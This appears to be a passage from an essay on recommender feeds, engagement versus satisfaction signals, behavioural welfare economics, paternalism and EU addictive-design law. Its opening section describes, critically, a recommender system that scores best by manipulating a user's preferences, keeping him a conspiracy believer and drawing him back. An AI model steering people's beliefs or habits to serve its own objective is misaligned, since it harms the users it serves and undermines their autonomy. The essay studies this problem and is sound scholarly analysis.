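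Scoring the system by his initial preferences protects him only if it learns them before he becomes a believer. If he already believes by then, the system will score best by keeping him a believer, so it will draw him back in if he begins to lose interest.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also block changes they would welcome. Suppose the system encourages Bob to sing in a choir instead of encouraging conspiracy theories. He is shy and dreads the idea, but loves it once he has gone. With the same numbers, a system that serves his initial preferences will never suggest the choir. Scoring moment by moment over a single day would block it too, because that day would include his dread but not his later enjoyment.

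The tables for the choir and the conspiracies contain the same numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can recommend one and reject the other. Shortening the period would spare Bob the conspiracies, but it favours clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either rewards unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious proposal lets a system take an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind he could reach. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's P* and has the same weakness. Bob's opinions of both the choir and the conspiracies differ between his two states of mind, so the system does nothing.

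Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how a system changes people's preferences, instead of picking one set of preferences to satisfy. They ask, among other things, whether a person would endorse the change on reflection and whether it rests on sound beliefs. These questions could distinguish the choir from the conspiracies, because Bob has to believe falsehoods to enjoy the conspiracies. They are less helpful for a woman who has come to prefer talking to a chatbot over seeing her friends. She may believe nothing false about it and endorse the change completely, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour alone can't show whether she is right.

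## Better signals than engagement

Engagement can't settle a question like that, so companies also collect other evidence. For each video, the program that ranks the feed predicts how likely the user is to click, like, share and so on, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. A new signal usually becomes one more prediction with its own weight, so the company has to decide both what to collect and how much weight to give it.

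### Asking about one video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views, and that under 2% of those appearances get a response. A video with 100,000 views would therefore collect fewer than ten answers.

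The answers are so few that clicks and watch times would swamp them, so Li and colleagues train a separate part of the ranking model on the answers alone. When a user liked one video and disliked another, training also pushes the main model to score the liked one higher. In a seven-day trial in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

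Facebook asks viewers how well a short video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that, judging by the answers, only 48.3% of the videos its earlier rules classed as a good match were one. A model trained on those answers raised the figure to 63.2%. Facebook now uses the model's predictions to give some videos a modest boost and rank others lower. In tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

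These trials show that a feed can be trained to please the people who answer surveys. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because engagement rose as well, so neither company had to choose between what people said and what kept them watching. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports another seven-day trial of a satisfaction-based ranking, but it counts watch time and time in the app as measures of satisfaction, and Kleinberg and colleagues' most moreish feed would be a success if scored that way.

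The wording of a question matters too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. Participants said that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently, and that people rarely choose anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. At one platform, the correlation between predicted and real answers was about 0.2, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation in real answers.

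Platforms can also ask about a whole session, which comes closer to asking whether someone regrets it. Some ask at the start of the next session, so they never hear from anyone who regretted the last one enough to stay away. Few ranking changes measurably affect the answers to these broader questions. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being after six months.

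### Whether people come back

Another signal is whether people are still using the service much later, on the theory that they eventually drop what does them no good. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases that support this theory. Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts in the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was growing by three months. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the low-quality content.

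Kuaishou has seen a similarly delayed effect in its search results. *SaFRO* (2026) describes a 60-day trial in which a ranking designed around satisfaction kept more users than one designed around engagement, and the gap widened over the course of the trial.

Companies can't wait two years to train each version of a feed, so they look for early predictors of retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked users of a large platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model based on past behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the post was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

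They then trained a model to predict the answer for every video. If p is the predicted chance that a user intends to return for more like it, the video's ranking score changes as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls in proportion to 0.38 − p.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

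The drop in complaints is encouraging, but when people say whether they will return, they are forecasting what they will do. A smoker asked whether she will buy another packet would correctly say "very likely", and a company that trained on her answer would learn to sell her cigarettes. Answers about whether a video was worth people's time also did not predict whether they returned, so at least from one day to the next, whether people return may have little to do with whether they are glad they did.

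### What the timing of visits can add

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the visits people make on impulse from those they make because the service is useful. They assume that each session makes further visits more likely for a while, and that the impulsive effect fades faster. After a time τ, a past session adds this much to the rate of visits:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁τ) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂τ).

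Here α₁ is the number of extra visits the session prompts through impulse, and α₂ is the number it prompts because it was useful. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, with β₁ larger. To compare an evening of gossip with a language lesson, suppose β₁ is 4 a day and β₂ is 1.

| | Gossip (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Lesson (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits prompted in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
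| Added visits per day, immediately afterwards | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Added visits per day, one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Added visits per day, two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A platform can tell the two sessions apart by their timing, but not by counting return visits alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform with enough data can learn both kinds of taste. It can then rank videos by the useful kind alone.

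Agarwal and colleagues tested this method only on simulated users, and it needs a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many. They suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. The method also fails when the two effects fade at the same speed.

The more serious problem is that the model leaves out long-term addiction. If cues kept triggering visits for years, the program would attribute this lasting effect to usefulness. Visit times can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but the designer has to assume that the slow one is good for the user.

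### Buttons and plain-language requests

Users can also tell a feed what they want directly, with buttons such as "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few per cent of users use such controls, except for following accounts. This doesn't show that the rest are content. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

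People rarely press feedback buttons, but the few presses can be informative. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. When Facebook used taps on the X in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, a survey measure of whether users found posts worth their time improved by 3.3%. But people also report or block posts to reduce someone else's audience, so these actions don't always show what they want to see themselves.

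Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". A language model judges how well sample items fit sample requests, and a faster model learns to imitate its judgements. The feed then ranks each item by

usual score + w × (how well it fits the request).

Suppose someone asks for fewer war films. A war film has a usual score of 0.9 and a score of 0.1 for fitting the request, while a nature documentary scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the weight w on the second score is 0.2, the war film wins by 0.92 to 0.76. If w is 0.5, the documentary wins by 1.0 to 0.95. Whoever sets w decides whether the request has any effect. That would normally be the platform, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set it.

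In the study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied when typing requests than when using ordinary filters, and their engagement didn't fall. But this was a small group of film enthusiasts who had been invited to type requests, and people who ignore a button may not type a request either.

### Using one button to interpret everything else

Because so few people press these buttons, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses the presses to infer what other behaviour means. The paper studies Twitter notifications and assumes that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. Pressing the button is therefore an anchor, the one behaviour whose meaning the designer fixes in advance.

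Suppose, using invented numbers, that people press the button on 2% of the notifications they open and don't value, and on 0.14% of those they reply to. Then 0.14/2, or 7%, of the notifications they reply to were unwanted, so a notification that gets a reply has a 93% chance of being valued. The full model started from an even chance that a notification was valuable and raised the probability to 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply.

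These figures depend heavily on the details of the model. An earlier version left out people's tendency to open a notification before they press the button. It therefore treated the extra presses as a sign that opened notifications were unwanted, and watching a video lowered the probability to 25%. Milli and colleagues corrected the model because this result looked unreasonable, so their own sense of what people value influenced the choice of model.

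They acknowledge this and write that the choice of anchor helps to give "value" its meaning. The high figure for replies shows what this anchor can miss. Someone who replies angrily to political posts may never ask to see fewer of them, even though the later audit found that users didn't want the political posts Twitter's ranking chose.

### Late-night autoplay and lunchtime choices

Milli and colleagues also note that watching a video presumably became a weaker signal once Twitter began autoplaying videos. Bernheim and Rangel's method can handle such a case if the platform also has data on choices users made in a better setting.

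Suppose an app offers a woman a cooking lesson and a prank clip. After 11 p.m., autoplay starts the clip unless she taps the lesson within five seconds. At lunchtime, she can add one of them to a list to watch that evening.

| Setting | Cooking lesson | Prank clip |
|---|---|---|
| After 11 p.m., with autoplay | 8 | 32 |
| At lunchtime, for the evening | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 32 |

A program that assumes noisy rationality and pools all 52 observations ranks the clip higher, by ln(32/20), or 0.47. P* ranks neither above the other. If the analyst considers late-night autoplay suspect and drops it from the welfare-relevant domain, only the lunchtime choices remain, and the lesson ranks higher. A more cautious designer could keep the late-night views but count each as a fraction of a lunchtime choice. The lesson then ranks higher if that fraction is below a half.

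The designer needs a reason to distrust the late-night choices, and swapping the videos could provide one. For the next 40 nights, autoplay could start the lesson instead of the prank clip. If the user lets the lesson run on 30 of those nights, she was mostly accepting whatever came on. If she switches to the prank clip on 30, autoplay wasn't the reason she watched it before. She may want something undemanding when she is tired and fail to foresee this at lunch, much as the office workers misjudged their later hunger when they chose snacks. In that case, her late-night choices would be the better guide to what she wants.

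Users of real platforms make many choices ahead of time, such as following an account, bookmarking a post or registering for an event. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought these choices predicted retention better than quick reactions do, which is a reason to give them more weight. Limits on daily use, like those in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, also show how much someone wants to watch, but not which videos.

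Relying on such choices alone has drawbacks. A chronological feed, for example, depends largely on whom people chose to follow in the past. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual ranking had also been screening for quality.

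### Are considered answers truer?

Most of these methods assume that people reveal more about what they want when they stop to think, but the people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond, matching them by age, region and past activity. This can't correct for differences that the platform doesn't record, such as mood. The timing of the question also affects which videos the answers cover. Kuaishou asks only after seven seconds or half the video, so it gets no answers about videos that people skip at once, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues asked about skipped videos too.

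People also describe themselves flatteringly. A man may say that a documentary about the national debt was worth his time because he thinks it ought to have been. Some platforms avoid this by asking whether a post would make other people angry, which is easier to admit than being angered by it oneself. But the answer is then about other people, and the respondent may be wrong about them or unlike them.

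Even a sincere answer can be mistaken, because people don't always know their own tastes. The evidence on how well they know them is mixed. When Bakhshi and colleagues asked users whether they would return, the answers contained information that was missing from the record of their behaviour. But the users were predicting only the next day, when little about them would have changed. It is harder for someone to know whether a year of cooking lessons would make them happier than a year of pranks.

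A considered answer is stronger evidence when other signals support it, especially signals with different weaknesses. People may describe themselves flatteringly in surveys, for example, while addiction can inflate retention. If people rate a kind of video badly and choose something else in advance, but still return to it every night, a company has good reason to suspect a problem, though none of these signals would establish one alone.

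### Values instead of preferences

Some researchers think the problem is trying to learn preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and others, as summarised by Smart and colleagues, reject the ideas that preferences adequately represent what people value and that being rational just means satisfying as many of them as possible. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) develop an alternative in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that a ranking of options mixes a person's values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, with no way to tell them apart. A ranking also leaves out reasons, so someone who puts work before family looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss.

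Behavioural economists try to filter out choices that don't reflect what a person wants. Edelman and colleagues reply that this requires a judgement from outside the preferences, about what counts as full information or as a mere ancillary condition. They prefer to build such judgements in from the start, using what they call thick models of value. These models represent what a person cares about, why it matters to her and how it fits with her other values. The models also limit what can count as a value, so that love or responsibility would qualify and a craving would not. Edelman and colleagues compare these limits to a grammar, which constrains sentences without determining what anyone says.

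If a user asked for help with her health, an assistant built this way might learn that she wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. A feed could prompt her to say what she means by keeping in touch with friends, then check whether an hour of scrolling helped her do any of it. The same approach could cover norms (shared rules that people expect each other to follow, such as keeping promises), which a ranking of one person's options represents poorly.

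One objection is that someone must then choose the values, or at least write the grammar. A designer who thinks prank clips are a fad will build a system that treats a fondness for them as noise. Smart and colleagues complain that alignment research hardly addresses whose values a system should follow, and cite an argument that lasting moral disagreement makes alignment impossible. Edelman and colleagues answer that preferences aren't neutral either, because nobody can ask about every comparison, and choosing which ones to ask about requires a theory of what matters.

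That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks surveys and clicks avoid value judgements. It doesn't show that designers will judge well, and Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The approach will be hardest to apply to people who can give reasons for their preferences. The woman who prefers her chatbot may say that she values being listened to in a friendship and that the chatbot listens better. The system must then either accept her account or treat her as having misunderstood friendship.

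## When may a choice be overruled?

A designer who decides that the woman has misunderstood friendship, and has the chatbot steer her back towards her friends, is being paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is never enough reason to compel him. Part of his case was that outsiders usually know less about a person's interests than that person does, so they tend to get it wrong when they interfere. Research on defaults, present bias and addiction weakens this part of his case by showing that people can misjudge their own interests, but it doesn't show that outsiders would judge them better.

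### Steering that leaves every option open

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed libertarian paternalism, the view that a planner may steer people as long as they can easily go the other way. Their best-known example is a cafeteria director who notices that customers' choices depend on how she arranges the food. She could use the arrangement she thinks best for them, pick one at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein think the first option is clearly the most reasonable. In their later book *Nudge*, they write that steering should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

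The argument has four premises:

1. People sometimes make choices they would change if they had full information, unlimited ability to think and enough willpower.
2. The way someone sets up a choice affects what people pick.
3. Someone has to set it up one way or another.
4. Anyone who dislikes the result can easily choose something else.

The American company that changed its retirement plan illustrates the second premise well. The third is true of the order of dishes on a counter, but not of a tax or a warning label, which a government need not introduce. The fourth is in some tension with the second, because a default often works because people never get round to changing it, and those people can't escape it as easily as the argument requires.

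"As judged by themselves" also leaves open when people do the judging. Sunstein addressed this in a 2018 reply to the economist Robert Sugden. Some people already know where they want to go, and steering helps them get there, as a navigation app does. Others have a self-control problem and would like help with it. In a third group of cases, people would be content with whichever outcome the planner steered them to, or would come to prefer it because of the steering. Sunstein accepts that his criterion gives no single answer in this third group, which includes both Bob and the choir and Bob and the conspiracy theories.

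Colin Camerer and four co-authors, including Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, made a more cautious proposal in their 2003 article *Regulation for Conservatives*. They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. Such a rule is worth having if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0,

where p is the share of people who make the mistake, B is what the rule gains each of them, C is what it costs each of the others, I is the cost of running it per person, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits per person.

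An American rule gives people a three-day cooling-off period to cancel many door-to-door purchases. Suppose one buyer in five would regret a vacuum cleaner and save $300 by cancelling, while the wait costs each of the others $5. Leaving out administration and profits, the average net gain is 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 5 = $56 per buyer. If only one buyer in fifty would regret it, the gain is still 0.02 × 300 − 0.98 × 5 = $1.10. A regulator can therefore be very unsure how many people make mistakes and still have a good case for the rule. But she has to assume that when buyers cancel, their later judgment is better than the one they made on the doorstep.

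### Is there a rational person inside?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden attacked the first premise in a 2016 article on what they call preference purification. In their view, behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. The economist corrects for the mistakes and tries to satisfy the inner agent's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden question whether there is any reason to expect such an agent to exist.

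Suppose a woman in the cafeteria takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has ordinary human feelings but never reasons badly or lacks attention or self-control. This description doesn't imply that SuperReasoner would pick the same dessert in both cases. Cake may look more appealing when it comes first, and finding it so isn't an error of logic. If so, a planner who corrects for all the woman's mistakes is still left with her two conflicting choices.

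This objection is strong in the cake case, and I find it hard to think of a reply that doesn't begin by assuming the woman has a favourite.

It is much weaker for the man with the tonic or the American pedestrian in London, where correcting one false belief settles what the person wants. Cases involving willpower fall in between. Someone with perfect self-control could carry out a plan to go to bed or a plan to keep scrolling, so imagining a person with more self-control doesn't show which plan is his.

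### Opportunity as the standard

Sugden would drop the search for true preferences. In a 2004 article, and at length in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he argues that opportunity matters instead, and that each person is better placed with more options than with fewer, whatever she does with them. This standard doesn't depend on what she prefers, so her preferences need not be consistent. It suits someone who regards all her actions, past, present and future, as her own, including those that reverse earlier plans.

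On this view, the man who plans to go to bed and then scrolls is not puzzling, because he had the chance both to plan and to change his mind, and he did both. Sugden thinks economists should advise people like him, as parties to a bargain, rather than an imaginary planner with the power to arrange their lives.

The difficulty is that some people ask for fewer options. The guest wanted the crisps out of reach, and some smokers pay to be held to a plan. Sugden doubts that such wishes are as common as behavioural economists suppose. The gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less support his view, but the phone users who kept their limits for weeks don't. A binding limit is also hard to judge by how much opportunity it gives people, because it adds an option now and removes one later.

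### What a planner would need to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that even if people have true preferences, planners lack the knowledge to help them. In their 2009 article, *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, and their 2020 book, *Escaping Paternalism*, they argue that a planner would have to know what people really want, how strong each bias is, what people already do to counter it, how their biases interact, and how much all of this varies from person to person.

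Interacting biases are the most awkward item on the list, because correcting only one of them can make a person's choices worse. Suppose smoking will do a woman harm worth 10. She thinks the harm is 20, but present bias makes her give it half weight, so she counts it as 10 and decides as she should. An official who measures only her present bias will add a tax of 5, which raises the total she counts to 15. She will then refuse to smoke even when it is worth 12 to her, which is more than the harm. If the official corrects only her belief instead, she will count the harm as 5 and smoke even when it is worth only 7 to her.

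Rizzo and Whitman argue that officials and voters have biases too. Officials can overreact to a recent scandal or care too much about the next election, and they don't bear the consequences of misjudging someone else's choices. Each small intervention may also make the next one easier to defend, since the idea of "true preferences" is vague enough to support many policies.

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels, reports an experiment in which some participants decided which options others would have. The options were payments at different dates, so an impatient chooser could take less money sooner. The participants in charge often removed the impatient options because they believed this helped, even when they could have given advice instead. They did so even when every payment was in the future, when present bias gives no reason to interfere.

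Ambuehl and colleagues found that participants acted as if they wanted others to live up to the ideals they held for themselves. Participants didn't tend to remove the options they wished they could resist, as they would have if they were protecting others from temptations they struggled with themselves. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

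These participants were not regulators with evidence in front of them, and the stakes were modest. The result is still a serious problem for the "as judged by themselves" standard, because people who sincerely meant to help used their own judgement of a good life.

However, not knowing exactly what people want doesn't justify leaving everything alone. An app company has already chosen whether autoplay starts on or off, and it may have chosen on because that keeps people watching. This ignorance matters most for policies that need an exact number, such as a tax on each cigarette. An off switch requires much less knowledge, because each user decides whether to use it.

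### Should economists judge at all?

Gul and Pesendorfer raise a different objection in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They think economists should explain and predict how people behave within institutions, and leave it to therapists to improve people's goals. When economists call an outcome efficient, they mean that no available change would win everyone's agreement. This helps explain why institutions last, but it doesn't mean that anyone is happy.

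They are right that a theory of choice and a theory of the good life are separate. But the party host still has to decide about the crisps, and a government still has to decide what to allow. If economists decline to judge, someone else will judge with less evidence. Their notion of efficiency also has moral consequences once a government uses it to choose policies, whatever economists meant by it.

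### Bernheim's reply

Bernheim answered the critics in a 2021 article, *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He argues that people are the best judges of the things they care about for their own sake, but that their judgements about how to get those things can rest on false beliefs. An analyst may therefore set a choice aside when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, but not because he disapproves of her ends.

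This answers much of the objection about the inner agent. Bernheim doesn't need the woman in the cafeteria to already have consistent preferences. She may form her judgement only when she reaches the counter, and form it differently each time. If she understood her options on both days, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, and the analyst reports that her welfare is ambiguous. The objection is much more damaging to Thaler and Sunstein, whose planner needs to know which dessert she would judge better.

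Bernheim has a good but not decisive case against Sugden. Another brand of harmful tonic gives the man with high blood pressure more opportunity but makes his life worse by his own standards, so counting his options isn't enough to tell how well his life is going. But Sugden is asking what people could agree to, and someone might reasonably accept the risk of bad purchases to keep officials from interfering with his choice of medicine.

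Gul and Pesendorfer's objection is easier to answer. A government choosing between policies needs some standard for comparing them, and Bernheim's mostly follows people's own choices while making allowance for those based on a clear misunderstanding.

Bernheim's defence does less to address the knowledge problem. Requiring evidence of a misunderstanding limits the damage an ignorant planner can do, but it doesn't stop officials from seeing misunderstanding wherever people fall short of the officials' ideals, and his own experiment suggests that they will be tempted to. Addiction is still the hardest case, because a smoker can choose her next cigarette without misunderstanding anything about it.

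### Addictive design in court and in law

Courts and lawmakers have begun to decide such questions about apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The companies had harmed her "by designing their services to be addictive", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

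A jury has an advantage over a planner because it hears evidence about a particular person and doesn't have to decide how many minutes the average user wants. But if the companies respond by changing the product, the change will affect millions of people the jury heard nothing about.

Early in 2026 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, which can push users towards "compulsive or prolonged use". In the Commission's view, TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, reports that a preliminary finding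 against Meta followed in April, over the risks of children under 13 getting access to Instagram and Facebook.

Two proposed laws go further and, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission presented the KIDS Act in September. Its Article 9, as Galissaire summarises it, bars social media and video platforms from working in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". Her list of such designs includes endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that users lose if they don't return regularly.

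The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November and covers adults too. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), its Article 17 recognises that features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks "can encourage compulsive or excessive use". She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigned for the law. The Act is only a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' Council had not yet taken positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

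"Compulsive", "prolonged" and "excessive" mean different things. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could lengthen sessions by adding hooks or by making the feed more interesting. Both changes prolong use, but only the hooks make it compulsive, and a regulator can't tell the two changes apart by session length. To call use "excessive", someone has to set a standard for how much is enough.

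The Digital Fairness Act contains the start of a standard. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like a purchase. Under the existing directive on unfair practices, whose substance the Act would carry over, a central question is whether a practice impairs someone's ability to decide and leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. This is close to Bernheim's test. The second condition alone would cover too much, since almost any default changes some decisions, so the standard depends mainly on what counts as impairment.

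*Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the existing directive already forbids interfaces that use behavioural data to keep people online. One of its reasons is that these interfaces exploit the "dopamine cycle" and reduce autonomy. The dopamine claim adds little, because a brain signal can't show whether a choice deserves respect, so this reason depends on proving the loss of autonomy. Under the new Act, a regulator might not have to prove that loss, because any breach of the digital fairness chapter would count as unfair in itself.

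### From an off switch to a ban

These measures differ in how far they overrule a choice.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Digital Fairness Act, for addictive features | Every option, with the feature on unless she acts |
| Off by default | An option the Commission rejected for all consumers | Every option, with the feature off unless she acts |
| Ban on a feature | KIDS Act, for minors' feeds | The service without the feature |
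| Time limit | KIDS Act, an hour a day at ages 13 and 14 | Some use, under a parent's supervision |
| Ban on accounts | KIDS Act, under 13 | Almost nothing |

By Sugden's standard, the off switch is an improvement because it adds an option, and there is always a reason not to ban something people want. The two defaults are roughly equal by that standard if changing them is easy. P* can't rank them either, because they differ only in the frame. So justifying switching autoplay off for everyone requires evidence about who is making a mistake.

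The formula for asymmetric paternalism shows why the default is still attractive. Suppose an app has 100 users, and autoplay harms some of them by 2 units a week each and benefits each of the others by 1. If autoplay came with an off switch, a quarter of the harmed users would use it. If autoplay were off by default, a quarter of them would turn it on, as would everyone who benefits.

| Total weekly gain | 40 users harmed | 20 users harmed |
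|---|---|---|
| Off switch | 20 | 10 |
| Off by default | 60 | 30 |
| Ban | 20 | −40 |

Whether the ban does good or harm depends on a number that nobody knows well, whereas the new default helps in both columns if everyone who likes autoplay finds the setting. If half of them never find it, the default gains only 60 − 30 = 30 in the first column and loses 10 in the second. The setting therefore needs to be easy to find, but a company that wants autoplay on has a strong incentive to make it easy to find only for turning autoplay on.

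According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected the off default partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She finds this hard to accept, since 58% of the respondents to the Commission's own consultation who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to let consumers opt in. That figure is weak evidence of what users want, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the figure excludes everyone who opposed action. Her worry about repeating the experience of cookie consent is more persuasive. Companies made cookie consent tedious, and the resulting irritation became an argument against privacy law. An off switch hidden behind five menus could likewise irritate users and become an argument against regulating addictive design.

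An off switch is also least helpful to people with the worst problems. A user who foresees her lapses will press it at lunchtime, but one who wrongly expects to go to bed on time sees no need to, and one who is having a craving won't press it. Even the user who presses it at lunchtime can presumably undo it at midnight, unless the law gives her a way to lock it until morning.

Some bans are easy to defend on every view and don't require anyone to decide how much scrolling is good for people. The Digital Fairness Act would blacklist ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. A fake notification gives someone a false belief, so Bernheim would disregard the click it produces. Hiding the option to refuse behind several screens removes it in practice, so Sugden has reason to object too.

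Mill excluded children from his principle. Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026) argues that the logic of consumer protection suits adults but fails for children, because the design shapes the abilities they would need to consent to it. The standard "as judged by themselves" is also hard to apply when the self is still forming. This supports protecting children but not any particular age limit, and the KIDS Act sets several. Children under 13 couldn't have their own accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a parent's "mini account", which Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports would allow an hour a day. From 15 they could open their own accounts, with protections until 18.

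The protections would also apply to anyone the company hasn't confirmed is an adult. An adult who wants the ordinary feed would have to let the company check her age. That is a small burden for most people and a larger one for those who value anonymity, and it belongs in the formula under C.

A ban can also have a reason that isn't paternalistic. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, most TikTok users would have paid to have everyone on campus leave the platform for a month. No student could bring that about by quitting alone. A ban would give these users something they already wanted, much as a rule against littering does. It would still override the students who wanted to stay, but for the sake of the others rather than for their own good.

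### The price of lost time

The European Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that Domínguez de Olazábal says includes the value of lost time. An earlier Commission estimate put the harm from online problems at €7.9 billion a year, excluding lost time. The first figure measures harm that the law might prevent and the second measures existing harm, so the difference between them isn't the value of lost time.

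An hour spent cancelling a subscription is uncontroversially lost, because nobody wants to spend it that way. But an hour of autoplay is lost only if the viewer didn't want it, and that is the question in dispute. If an assessment counts such hours as harm, it can't also serve as evidence that they were harmful. The Act also covers much more than addictive features, so the assessment's total doesn't measure how much Article 17 would achieve.

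Even if everyone agreed which minutes were unwanted, the estimated loss would depend on the method. In the first weeks of Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits reduced phone use by about 24 minutes a day. If an analyst values an hour of free time at €10 and treats those minutes as worthless, the loss is €4 a day. Allcott and colleagues put it at 22 cents, about one-eighteenth as much, because people get something from scrolling even when they would rather have stopped. An assessment could give the total with and without the disputed hours, as Bernheim and Rangel would do with any choice that is only provisionally suspect.
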